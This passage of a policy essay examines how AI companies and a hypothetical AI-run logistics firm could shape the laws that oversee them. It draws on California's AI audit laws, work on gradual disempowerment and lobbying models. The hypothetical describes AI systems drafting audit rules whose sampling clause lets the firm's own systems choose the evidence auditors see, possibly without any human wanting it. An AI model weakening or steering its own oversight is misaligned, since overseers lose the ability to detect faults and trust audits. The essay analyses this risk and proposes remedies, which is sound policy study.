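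Mondaq's legal summary *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes strict independence rules for auditors. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, have interests likely to impair their judgment, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. But neither law requires a company to get an audit, and a company that gets one may reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

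CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that companies could not be left to "grade" their own "homework". Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said AI posed significant risks without effective guardrails. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, objecting to separate rules for California while national and international standards were still developing.

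On the exchange account, OpenAI gave politicians the public backing of a leading AI company and got laws it could easily accept. That backing could be valuable to a governor who had vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024. But OpenAI had reason to support laws like these even if nobody had made a deal.

On the persuasion account, OpenAI could tell legislators things they did not know about how its systems work and what an auditor could check. Its endorsement alone is weak evidence that the laws are good. The endorsement would have been stronger evidence if the laws had placed a heavy burden on OpenAI, since a company seldom asks for a burden without some reason. The alliance's opposition does suggest that some software companies expected the laws to be a nuisance.

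Bauer-Kahan and McNerney wanted independent audits, so under the subsidy account, OpenAI might have helped them draft technical language or persuade wavering colleagues. Its announcement on the day of signing came too late to help with either, because the legislature had finished its session on August 31. Telling the accounts apart would require the earlier drafts and a record of who asked for which changes. Free help would be a good explanation if the company had only corrected technical definitions, but an unlikely one if a draft had required audits and the requirement had disappeared after a meeting with the company.

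Companies may have hoped that mild laws would head off stricter ones, but stricter measures soon followed. On September 10 Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits for companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). On September 18 he ordered the state to carry out the audit laws sooner. His order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside leading AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. At the end of the month, top AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach based on industry self-regulation. The industry's support for a policy in one capital is therefore an unreliable guide to what it wants in general.

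### States that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Elections are the visible reason governments respond to people, but states also depend on people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. A government that treats people badly enough may lose revenue or have soldiers refuse its orders. If AI systems did most of this work and produced most of the taxable income, governments could neglect people with less risk to themselves.

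Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens as a result. AI profits could have the same effect. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

Lobbying would help this happen. Companies that replaced workers with AI would want laws that made doing so easier, and their profits would pay for more lobbying. This would not require any AI system to seek power or any company to bribe anyone.

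One objection is that institutions restrain each other, so voters could elect a government that kept the companies in check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can also lobby the state that regulates them, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Using one institution to correct another can also weaken the first. A government that taxed AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs, for example, would come to depend on those profits.

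This reply shows only that the checks could fail. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so income of this kind does not always make a government unresponsive. A company that replaces workers could also lose some political influence. If AI did the jobs of Senator DeConcini's 15,000 defense workers, their employer would have fewer voters behind it. It might make up for this with campaign spending. At $200 to $400 per vote, replacing 15,000 votes would cost $3 million to $6 million, which a large contractor could probably afford.

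### Whoever writes the draft

Officials can also lose control while the state still needs them. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read everything that reached the capital. Under the late Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried messages for the emperor came to decide which reports he saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject the reply, but then he needed another, so he usually approved it.

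Niu thinks AI could put modern officials in the same position. Search software selects the documents an official reads, and a language model writes the draft she signs. She can approve a fluent draft in a moment, but checking it properly means repeating much of the work, a problem Niu calls a "verification gap".

Suppose it takes the committee chair 10 hours to check a draft, and missing a bad provision would do her as much harm as losing 40 hours. She will check only if she thinks more than one draft in four has a bad provision. A supplier could therefore put bad provisions in almost a quarter of its drafts without giving her a reason to start checking. If she had a tool that cut the checking time to two hours, the limit would fall to one draft in 20. Free help may stop serving an ally's own goals once she stops checking it.

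Niu looked for signs of this in ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. After a government put more of its services online, a public database of AI failures was less likely to record any incident in that country. An improvement of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. Niu suggests that efficient administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them.

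The evidence is thin, with only 80 observations and a main estimate that falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A second version meets the standard but depends on six countries. Niu concedes that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that countries with better administration have fewer failures. In addition, the index measures online public services, not how much officials rely on AI for drafts.

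Niu answers the point about safer countries with two scandals over automated benefits systems, Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands. Both countries scored very well on digital government, yet their systems harmed people for long periods before the failures became widely known. The cases show that such failures can stay out of public view, but both ended in public inquiries, so the public did eventually find out.

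Niu proposes that AI systems record which documents they found but left out. Officials would have to give reasons before approving important drafts, and each such draft would come with a written case against it. Niu doubts that private organizations under competitive pressure would voluntarily accept the delay these steps cause, so the proposal relies on regulation and on the conditions governments set when they buy software. Those conditions would not cover a draft that a company gives to a committee for free.

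## How each account judges an AI-run organization that helps its overseers

A free draft is harder to assess when AI systems run the company that wrote it, and when the committee that receives it is deciding how to oversee that company. The following example is hypothetical.

AI systems run a logistics firm, routing its trucks, setting its prices and handling its dealings with government. Its human owners read a summary every quarter. A congressional committee is writing audit rules for AI-run firms. The firm makes no campaign contributions, but it gives the committee an analysis of audit methods, draft text for several sections of the bill, and answers to the staff's questions at any hour. As far as anyone can tell, the analysis is accurate. The chair has wanted rules like these for years and welcomes the help. One clause in the draft has auditors work from a sample of records that the firm's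 own systems select. The firm correctly points out that this would make audits much cheaper.

### Looking for a payment

On the exchange account, an investigator would look for a benefit to the chair, a condition attached to it, or suspicious timing. She got no money, job or contract. Nobody told her that the help depended on what she did with the draft. The help began when the committee started work on the bill, which is when any interested company would have got in touch. The investigator would find no quid pro quo to prosecute and would clear the firm.

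But the chair still received something valuable. Hall and Deardorff write that lobbyists give legislators "grants, not bribes", which fairly describes help that leaves her free to do as she likes. But if the firm did 400 hours of work that would have cost the committee $50 an hour, the help was worth $20,000, twice the $10,000 limit on a PAC contribution in Tullock's puzzle. The work may have cost the firm very little because AI did it. A researcher who judged the firm's influence by its lobbying spending would then find almost none. The firm's disclosure reports might not name a lobbyist either, because the registration rules depend on how much of a person's time goes into lobbying.

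The firm could also reward her without giving her cash. It could hire her after she retires, buy services from her brother's company, fund a charity she favors, open a depot in her district just before an election, or pass her private information about a political rival. It could also do free work on her highway bill, in which it has no interest. That work is easier to classify than the help with the audit rules because, on the subsidy account, a lobbyist helps with a bill he wants to advance. Free work on a bill he doesn't care about looks like a favor given in exchange for something else.

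The clearest sign of a bargain is a condition that someone stated before the chair made her decision. The timing of the firm's help is weaker evidence. If the firm helped most when she worked hardest on the audit rules, that would not point to a bargain, because help that works like a matching grant also rises with her effort. It would be more suspicious if the help stopped in the week she rewrote the sampling clause, but the firm might simply have decided that she was no longer an ally.

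A condition can also influence an overseer without anyone stating it. If the chair has left two staff positions empty because the firm does the work, she knows how much she would lose if the firm stopped helping. That alone may make her more lenient on the sampling clause.

An AI-run firm might be easier to investigate than human lobbyists because it may keep records of the instructions and messages behind each offer of help. Much of what human lobbyists plan is never written down. But under the clause in the draft, the firm's own systems would choose which of those records the auditors saw.

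### What the chair can believe

On the persuasion account, the absence of payment does little to show whether the firm's help is good for the public. The help is good if it leaves the chair better informed, which depends on whether she knows what the firm wants, can check its claims and can hear from someone on the other side.

Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can tell what a group wants. They say this is seldom difficult, because groups take public positions in testimony, reports and press releases, and because lying can ruin a lobbyist. Both points apply to the logistics firm's owners, who presumably want cheap audits, but less well to its AI systems, whose aims may have drifted from the owners'. If the firm has replaced or retrained those systems since last year, its earlier testimony may be a poor guide to what they will do now.

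The cheap-talk model gives a rough estimate of what the chair loses by not knowing how far the firm's preferred strictness is from the right level. Suppose the right strictness for audits is either 0 or 10, with equal chances, and the firm wants a level either 3 or 6 below the right one. As in the water example, she loses nothing if she knows the gap is 3, and 25 if she knows it is 6. If both kinds of firm were equally common and she could tell them apart, she would lose 12.5 on average.

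If she can't, a firm with a gap of 6 will always report that light audits are enough, while a firm with a gap of 3 will still tell the truth. She will hear "light audits are enough" three times in four, and it will be true in two-thirds of those cases. Her best response to that report is a strictness of about 3.3, and her average loss rises to about 16.7. The truthful firm also does worse because she no longer fully believes it, which gives it a reason to want a way to prove its aims.

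Checking the firm's claims would be difficult even if the firm were honest. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine four systems of regulation, including British financial services regulation and the EU's AI Act. They argue that regulators can no longer assume that a firm using autonomous AI knows and controls what it is doing, because much of the knowledge and control lies elsewhere in the AI supply chain. If the logistics firm bought its models from a developer, it may not be able to answer the committee's questions about how they behave. They also argue that supervising a firm after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. If so, the chair should not rely much on someone catching a false claim later. Their argument is a legal one, and they do not measure how often such supervision fails.

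A truckers' union, a safety group or a firm of auditors might object to the draft's sampling clause, and AI tools could help any of them write the objection, but they would not have the AI-run firm's records. Other AI-run firms would understand the issue best, but most of them would also like cheap audits, so they would have little reason to object.

A competitor might still object if the clause suited only one firm's technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers who know they lack expertise and get it from dominant technology companies. These companies often recommend standards that mirror their own practices and call them "best practices", knowing that competitors with different systems or less money will struggle to comply. Such a standard can look neutral to a chair who has seen only one company's systems. An honest firm might also propose it, because it knows its own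 methods best.

She also can't infer much from the apparent effort behind the analysis. According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people see a signal as costly when it is hard to fake, they can verify it and it requires some sacrifice from the sender. Generative AI may weaken all three qualities in written messages. The study also found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their writing, even though AI writing tools are now common. It concerned impressions of people, not companies, but committee staff could make the same mistake with a polished report.

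A dispute over air pollution in California shows how hard it has become to interpret political messages. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District rejected rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the agency had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through CiviClick, a company that calls its advocacy platform "AI-powered". Board items usually attract a handful of comments at most. The agency's staff wrote to a small sample of the senders to check that the emails were theirs. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

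CiviClick's chief executive said AI had not written the letters and that people might have forgotten sending them. The consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, so the board might have rejected the rules even without the emails. The agency concluded that it had too few replies to say whether the messages were authentic. If it had ignored all the messages, it would have ignored some people who meant what they sent.

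The campaign did have to pay to find people, and CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that one persuasive conversation with a voter costs about 5 cents in AI use and $3.68 once advertising is included, so almost all the money goes on getting the voter's attention. The logistics firm doesn't have this expense, because the committee's staff come to it with questions.

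On the persuasion account, accurate analysis is not enough to clear the firm. The chair can use what she can verify but should give little weight to the firm's assurances about its own systems.

### When each hour brings five more

On the subsidy account, the chair needs no persuading, so the question is how the help changes her work. In the earlier example, a human lobbyist who added half an hour to each of her hours cut her progress on other issues from 50 to 40. An AI-run firm could offer far more help. Suppose it adds five hours for each hour she spends on the audit rules. She again has 100 hours and cares equally about the audit rules and everything else (*w* = 1).

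The table applies Hall and Deardorff's formula to a case they did not consider, and the five-to-one match is invented.

| Her willingness to switch between issues (σ) | Her hours on the audit rules | The firm's hours | Progress on the audit rules | Progress on other issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, any σ | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 145 | 174 | 71 |
| 1 | 50 | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 2 | 86 | 429 | 514 | 14 |

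With the firm's help, each hour she spends on the audit rules produces six units of progress, while an hour on schools or roads still produces one. With σ = 2, she moves most of her time to the audit rules, and progress on other issues falls from 50 to about 14. With σ = 0.5, she spends some of the time she saves on other issues, and progress on them rises to about 71. The same offer can therefore reduce or increase her other work, and the verdict under this account depends on which it does.

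Nobody knows which is more realistic, because Hall and Deardorff did not estimate σ. Hall and Miler found that House Commerce Committee members who also held leadership posts on other committees made about one fewer comment supporting the EPA's clean air rule. This is evidence that work on different issues competes for a legislator's time, but it doesn't show how far she would shift her time if somebody made one kind of work much more productive.

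The firm may be the first to learn how readily each legislator drops her other work, which σ measures. Hall and Deardorff remark that only a lobbyist with a close, recurring relationship with a legislator could estimate her σ. An AI-run firm that kept a record of its dealings with every office could estimate it for all of them. In the example, an hour of the firm's time adds about 1.1 units of progress on the audit rules when σ is 2, and about 0.9 when σ is 0.5. A firm that wanted the most progress per hour would therefore favor legislators who were quick to drop their other work, even if it didn't mean to distract anyone.

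### Whether any person wanted the policy

In the standard models of all three accounts, a company has a single aim. The water company lobbied for a strict standard because its owners would make more money. The logistics firm's sampling clause might have no such explanation. Perhaps the owners told the systems to keep compliance costs down, the systems found that self-selected samples were the cheapest kind of audit, and no human read the clause before it went to the committee.

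Nay worried about this kind of unintended influence and asked where a helpful tool ends and AI influence on the law begins, but left the question open. One practical test is whether any human principal (a person on whose behalf the firm acts, such as an owner) wanted the policy.

The owners might have objected to the clause if someone had asked them. Audits protect the owners as well as the public, because they are one of the few ways the owners could learn that their systems had drifted. A clause that let the systems choose the evidence would make audits cheaper but protect the owners less. Ordinary companies have a similar problem, since shareholders rely on financial audits to check on managers who might prefer weaker audits.

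The answer could also be somewhere between yes and no, because an owner may have approved a general goal that led to the clause or signed a summary that left it out. Most shareholders of ordinary companies could not name a bill their company lobbies on, so delegation alone is not alarming. But at those companies, a legislator can usually find and question a person who chose the position. At the logistics firm, there may be nobody to question except the systems that wrote the clause.

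Whether the clause has a human sponsor does not determine whether it is good or harmful. An owner who knowingly wanted useless audits would be worse than a system that proposed a bad idea by accident, and everyone might be happy with an unsponsored clause once they understood it. It is still worth asking whether a sponsor exists, because the answer establishes whether anyone has the authority, and enough understanding, to withdraw the proposal when the chair finds a problem with it. Hall and Deardorff also defend lobbying on the grounds that it helps legislators do more for their constituents, and this defense fails for a policy that no constituent or owner wanted.

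### Truck weights and audit rules

The firm might also help the committee with a bill on truck weights. It would have the usual interest in a favorable rule and could shade its analysis. But if the rule turned out badly, inspectors could measure the damage to roads, and the committee could change the rule. Help with the firm's own oversight is different because a mistake there makes other mistakes harder to find.

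Suppose a yearly audit has a 60 percent chance of finding a particular fault in the firm's systems. The fault has about a 6 percent chance of going undetected through three audits. If the sampling clause cuts the chance of finding it to 20 percent, its chance of going undetected through all three rises to about 51 percent. The committee may read those three clean reports as proof that the rules are working.

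The distinction also changes how to read the subsidy table. With σ = 0.5, the firm puts 145 hours into the audit rules and the chair's own hours on them fall from 50 to 29, though schools and roads gain from the help. This might be a sensible division of labor for a truck-weight bill, but for audit rules it means the overseer is less involved in designing the oversight.

If a simple grant gave the legislator 100 hours of finished work on the audit rules, she would spend all her own time on other issues. Her other causes would benefit, but the firm would have written its own audit rules. Hall and Deardorff's model can't represent this loss because it counts an hour of work as equally useful whether the legislator or the lobbyist does it. Hall and Miler's doubts about overseers who depend on lobbyists come closer to addressing the problem.

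### Why free help is weak evidence of bad intent

Ordinary regulated firms also help their overseers write rules. Merck drafted vaccine legislation, and lobbyists for Citigroup wrote most of a House bill. An alarmed reader might see the logistics firm's help as a warning, because a firm that wanted to escape oversight would start by making itself useful to its overseers. But a reader who finds the firm sinister for sending a draft should be equally suspicious of much of the American economy.

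Companies may also use information less aggressively than critics of the AI industry suppose. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to federal agencies. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They also repeat regulation scholar Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule which matches one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

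This evidence has limited bearing on the logistics firm. Wendy Wagner's "information capture" works partly through volume, and comparing comments of equal length leaves volume out. Tran and colleagues also removed reports that commenters had attached. They found that trade associations, which often speak for business, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. Most importantly, they studied public comments, which opponents can read and answer, while the logistics firm is helping the staff in private. They note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying and congressional testimony. An AI-run firm could also add citations to everything it sent with almost no effort.

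A better objection is that rules written without expertise are often bad rules. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The logistics firm knows things about auditing AI-run firms that the committee needs to learn, and a chair who refused to listen might write rules that missed the real dangers. Accepting information also doesn't oblige officials to follow it. Tran and colleagues describe another study, of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Agencies can be selective because they have their own experts, but a committee that relies on the firm for both the facts and the drafting is less able to disagree with it.

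False alarms also do harm. Suppose that 10 of 200 AI-run firms are trying to weaken their own oversight, and that all 10 offer free help, as do half of the other 190. Only 10 of the 105 firms offering help are then trying to weaken oversight. An offer should therefore raise the chair's estimate that a firm is doing so from 5 percent to about 10 percent, which is a reason to look more closely but hardly a reason to accuse anyone.

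If she refused all 105 offers, she would lose the help of 95 honest firms to avoid 10 bad ones. That makes sense only if a bad firm's help does more than 9.5 times as much harm as an honest firm's help does good. This seems unlikely for truck weights but possible for audit rules, where a bad clause can hide other faults for years. She could also have independent reviewers check the drafts. If they caught eight of the ten bad drafts and approved all the good ones, refusing every offer would make sense only if a bad draft did more than 47.5 times as much harm as a good one did good. Punishing firms for offering help openly could also lead them to offer it through trade associations or friendly nonprofits, where it would be harder to trace.

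It is therefore premature to infer bad intent, as the alarmed reading does. That reading is more persuasive as an argument about risk, because the chair would be relying on the firm to design its own audits and could be badly wrong about the firm, whatever its intentions.

### Remedies and the evidence that should change the verdict

Each account favors a different remedy. If the danger is payment, the natural remedy is to limit what officials may receive, including free work. The limit should depend on what the work is worth to the office, because work by AI may cost the firm almost nothing. In the example with σ = 2, limiting the match to half an hour per hour would leave progress on other issues at 40 instead of 14. But the same limit would apply to public interest groups, many of which can offer only free research.

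If the danger is one-sided persuasion, the committee needs someone to argue against the draft. It could pay outside experts to do this and give them access to the same records as the firm. The committee also needs to know what the firm wants, but according to Li, American law does not make lobbyists disclose their policy positions. A register could require the firm to state its position on each clause and name the person who set the aim, or say that no person did.

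Li's model adds a complication for such a register. When a lobbyist's aims are known, a politician gains credit for defying him, so he needs better evidence to persuade her. But if the public will later learn whether she was right, she gains that credit only when she turns out to be right, and he can persuade her with weaker evidence. In the model, the public may therefore be better off not learning how the decision turned out. This is a poor reason to stop checking whether audit rules work, since the committee needs those checks to fix the rules.

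If the danger is dependence and neglected work, the committee needs independent public expertise. More staff alone would do limited good while the firm's offer stands. With σ = 2, doubling the chair's own hours to 200 would raise progress on other issues only from 14 to 29, and she would need 350 hours to get it back to 50. Offering her public help with the other issues on the same terms would be more effective. If public staff added five hours to each hour she spent on schools and roads, she would again divide her time equally, and progress would reach 300 on both the firm's issue and the others.

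New staff might not stay on the work they were hired for. Hall and Miler cite a 1978 argument by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle that when Congress adds oversight staff, legislators divert some of the new staff's work to other priorities, though at least some of it does expand oversight. The committee would need people whose only job was to check the audit rules. Government resources also matter outside Congress. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on industry to regulate itself, can be ill-suited to AI agents, and gives the level of government resources as one reason.

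The table sets out what the chair, or someone investigating her committee, should look for.

| Concern | Evidence that should increase suspicion | Evidence that should reduce it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment (exchange) | The firm stated a condition in advance, did free work on unrelated bills, or offered jobs, contracts or gifts to a favored charity | The firm kept helping after the chair rejected its clauses | Limits on transfers, including free work, by their value to the official |
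| One-sided evidence (persuasion) | The firm refused outside access to its records, left out unfavorable results, or faced no capable opponent | Independent experts repeated the analysis and reached the same result | Opposing review with equal access, and disclosure of the firm's positions |
| Displaced work and dependence (subsidy) | Work on other issues fell after the help began, or the committee could no longer write or check the rules itself | Work on other issues rose, and the committee's own staff rewrote the draft | Independent public expertise, both for the audit rules and for neglected issues |
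| No human principal | No owner or board member could explain the clause, or the owners objected once they understood it | A named person chose the position, understood it and could withdraw it | Disclosure of who set the aim and who approved the text |
| Weaker oversight of the firm itself | The draft let the firm choose the evidence, the auditor or the test | The draft made the firm's own faults easier to find, at some cost to the firm | Separate authorship of the audit rules, with the firm limited to giving evidence |
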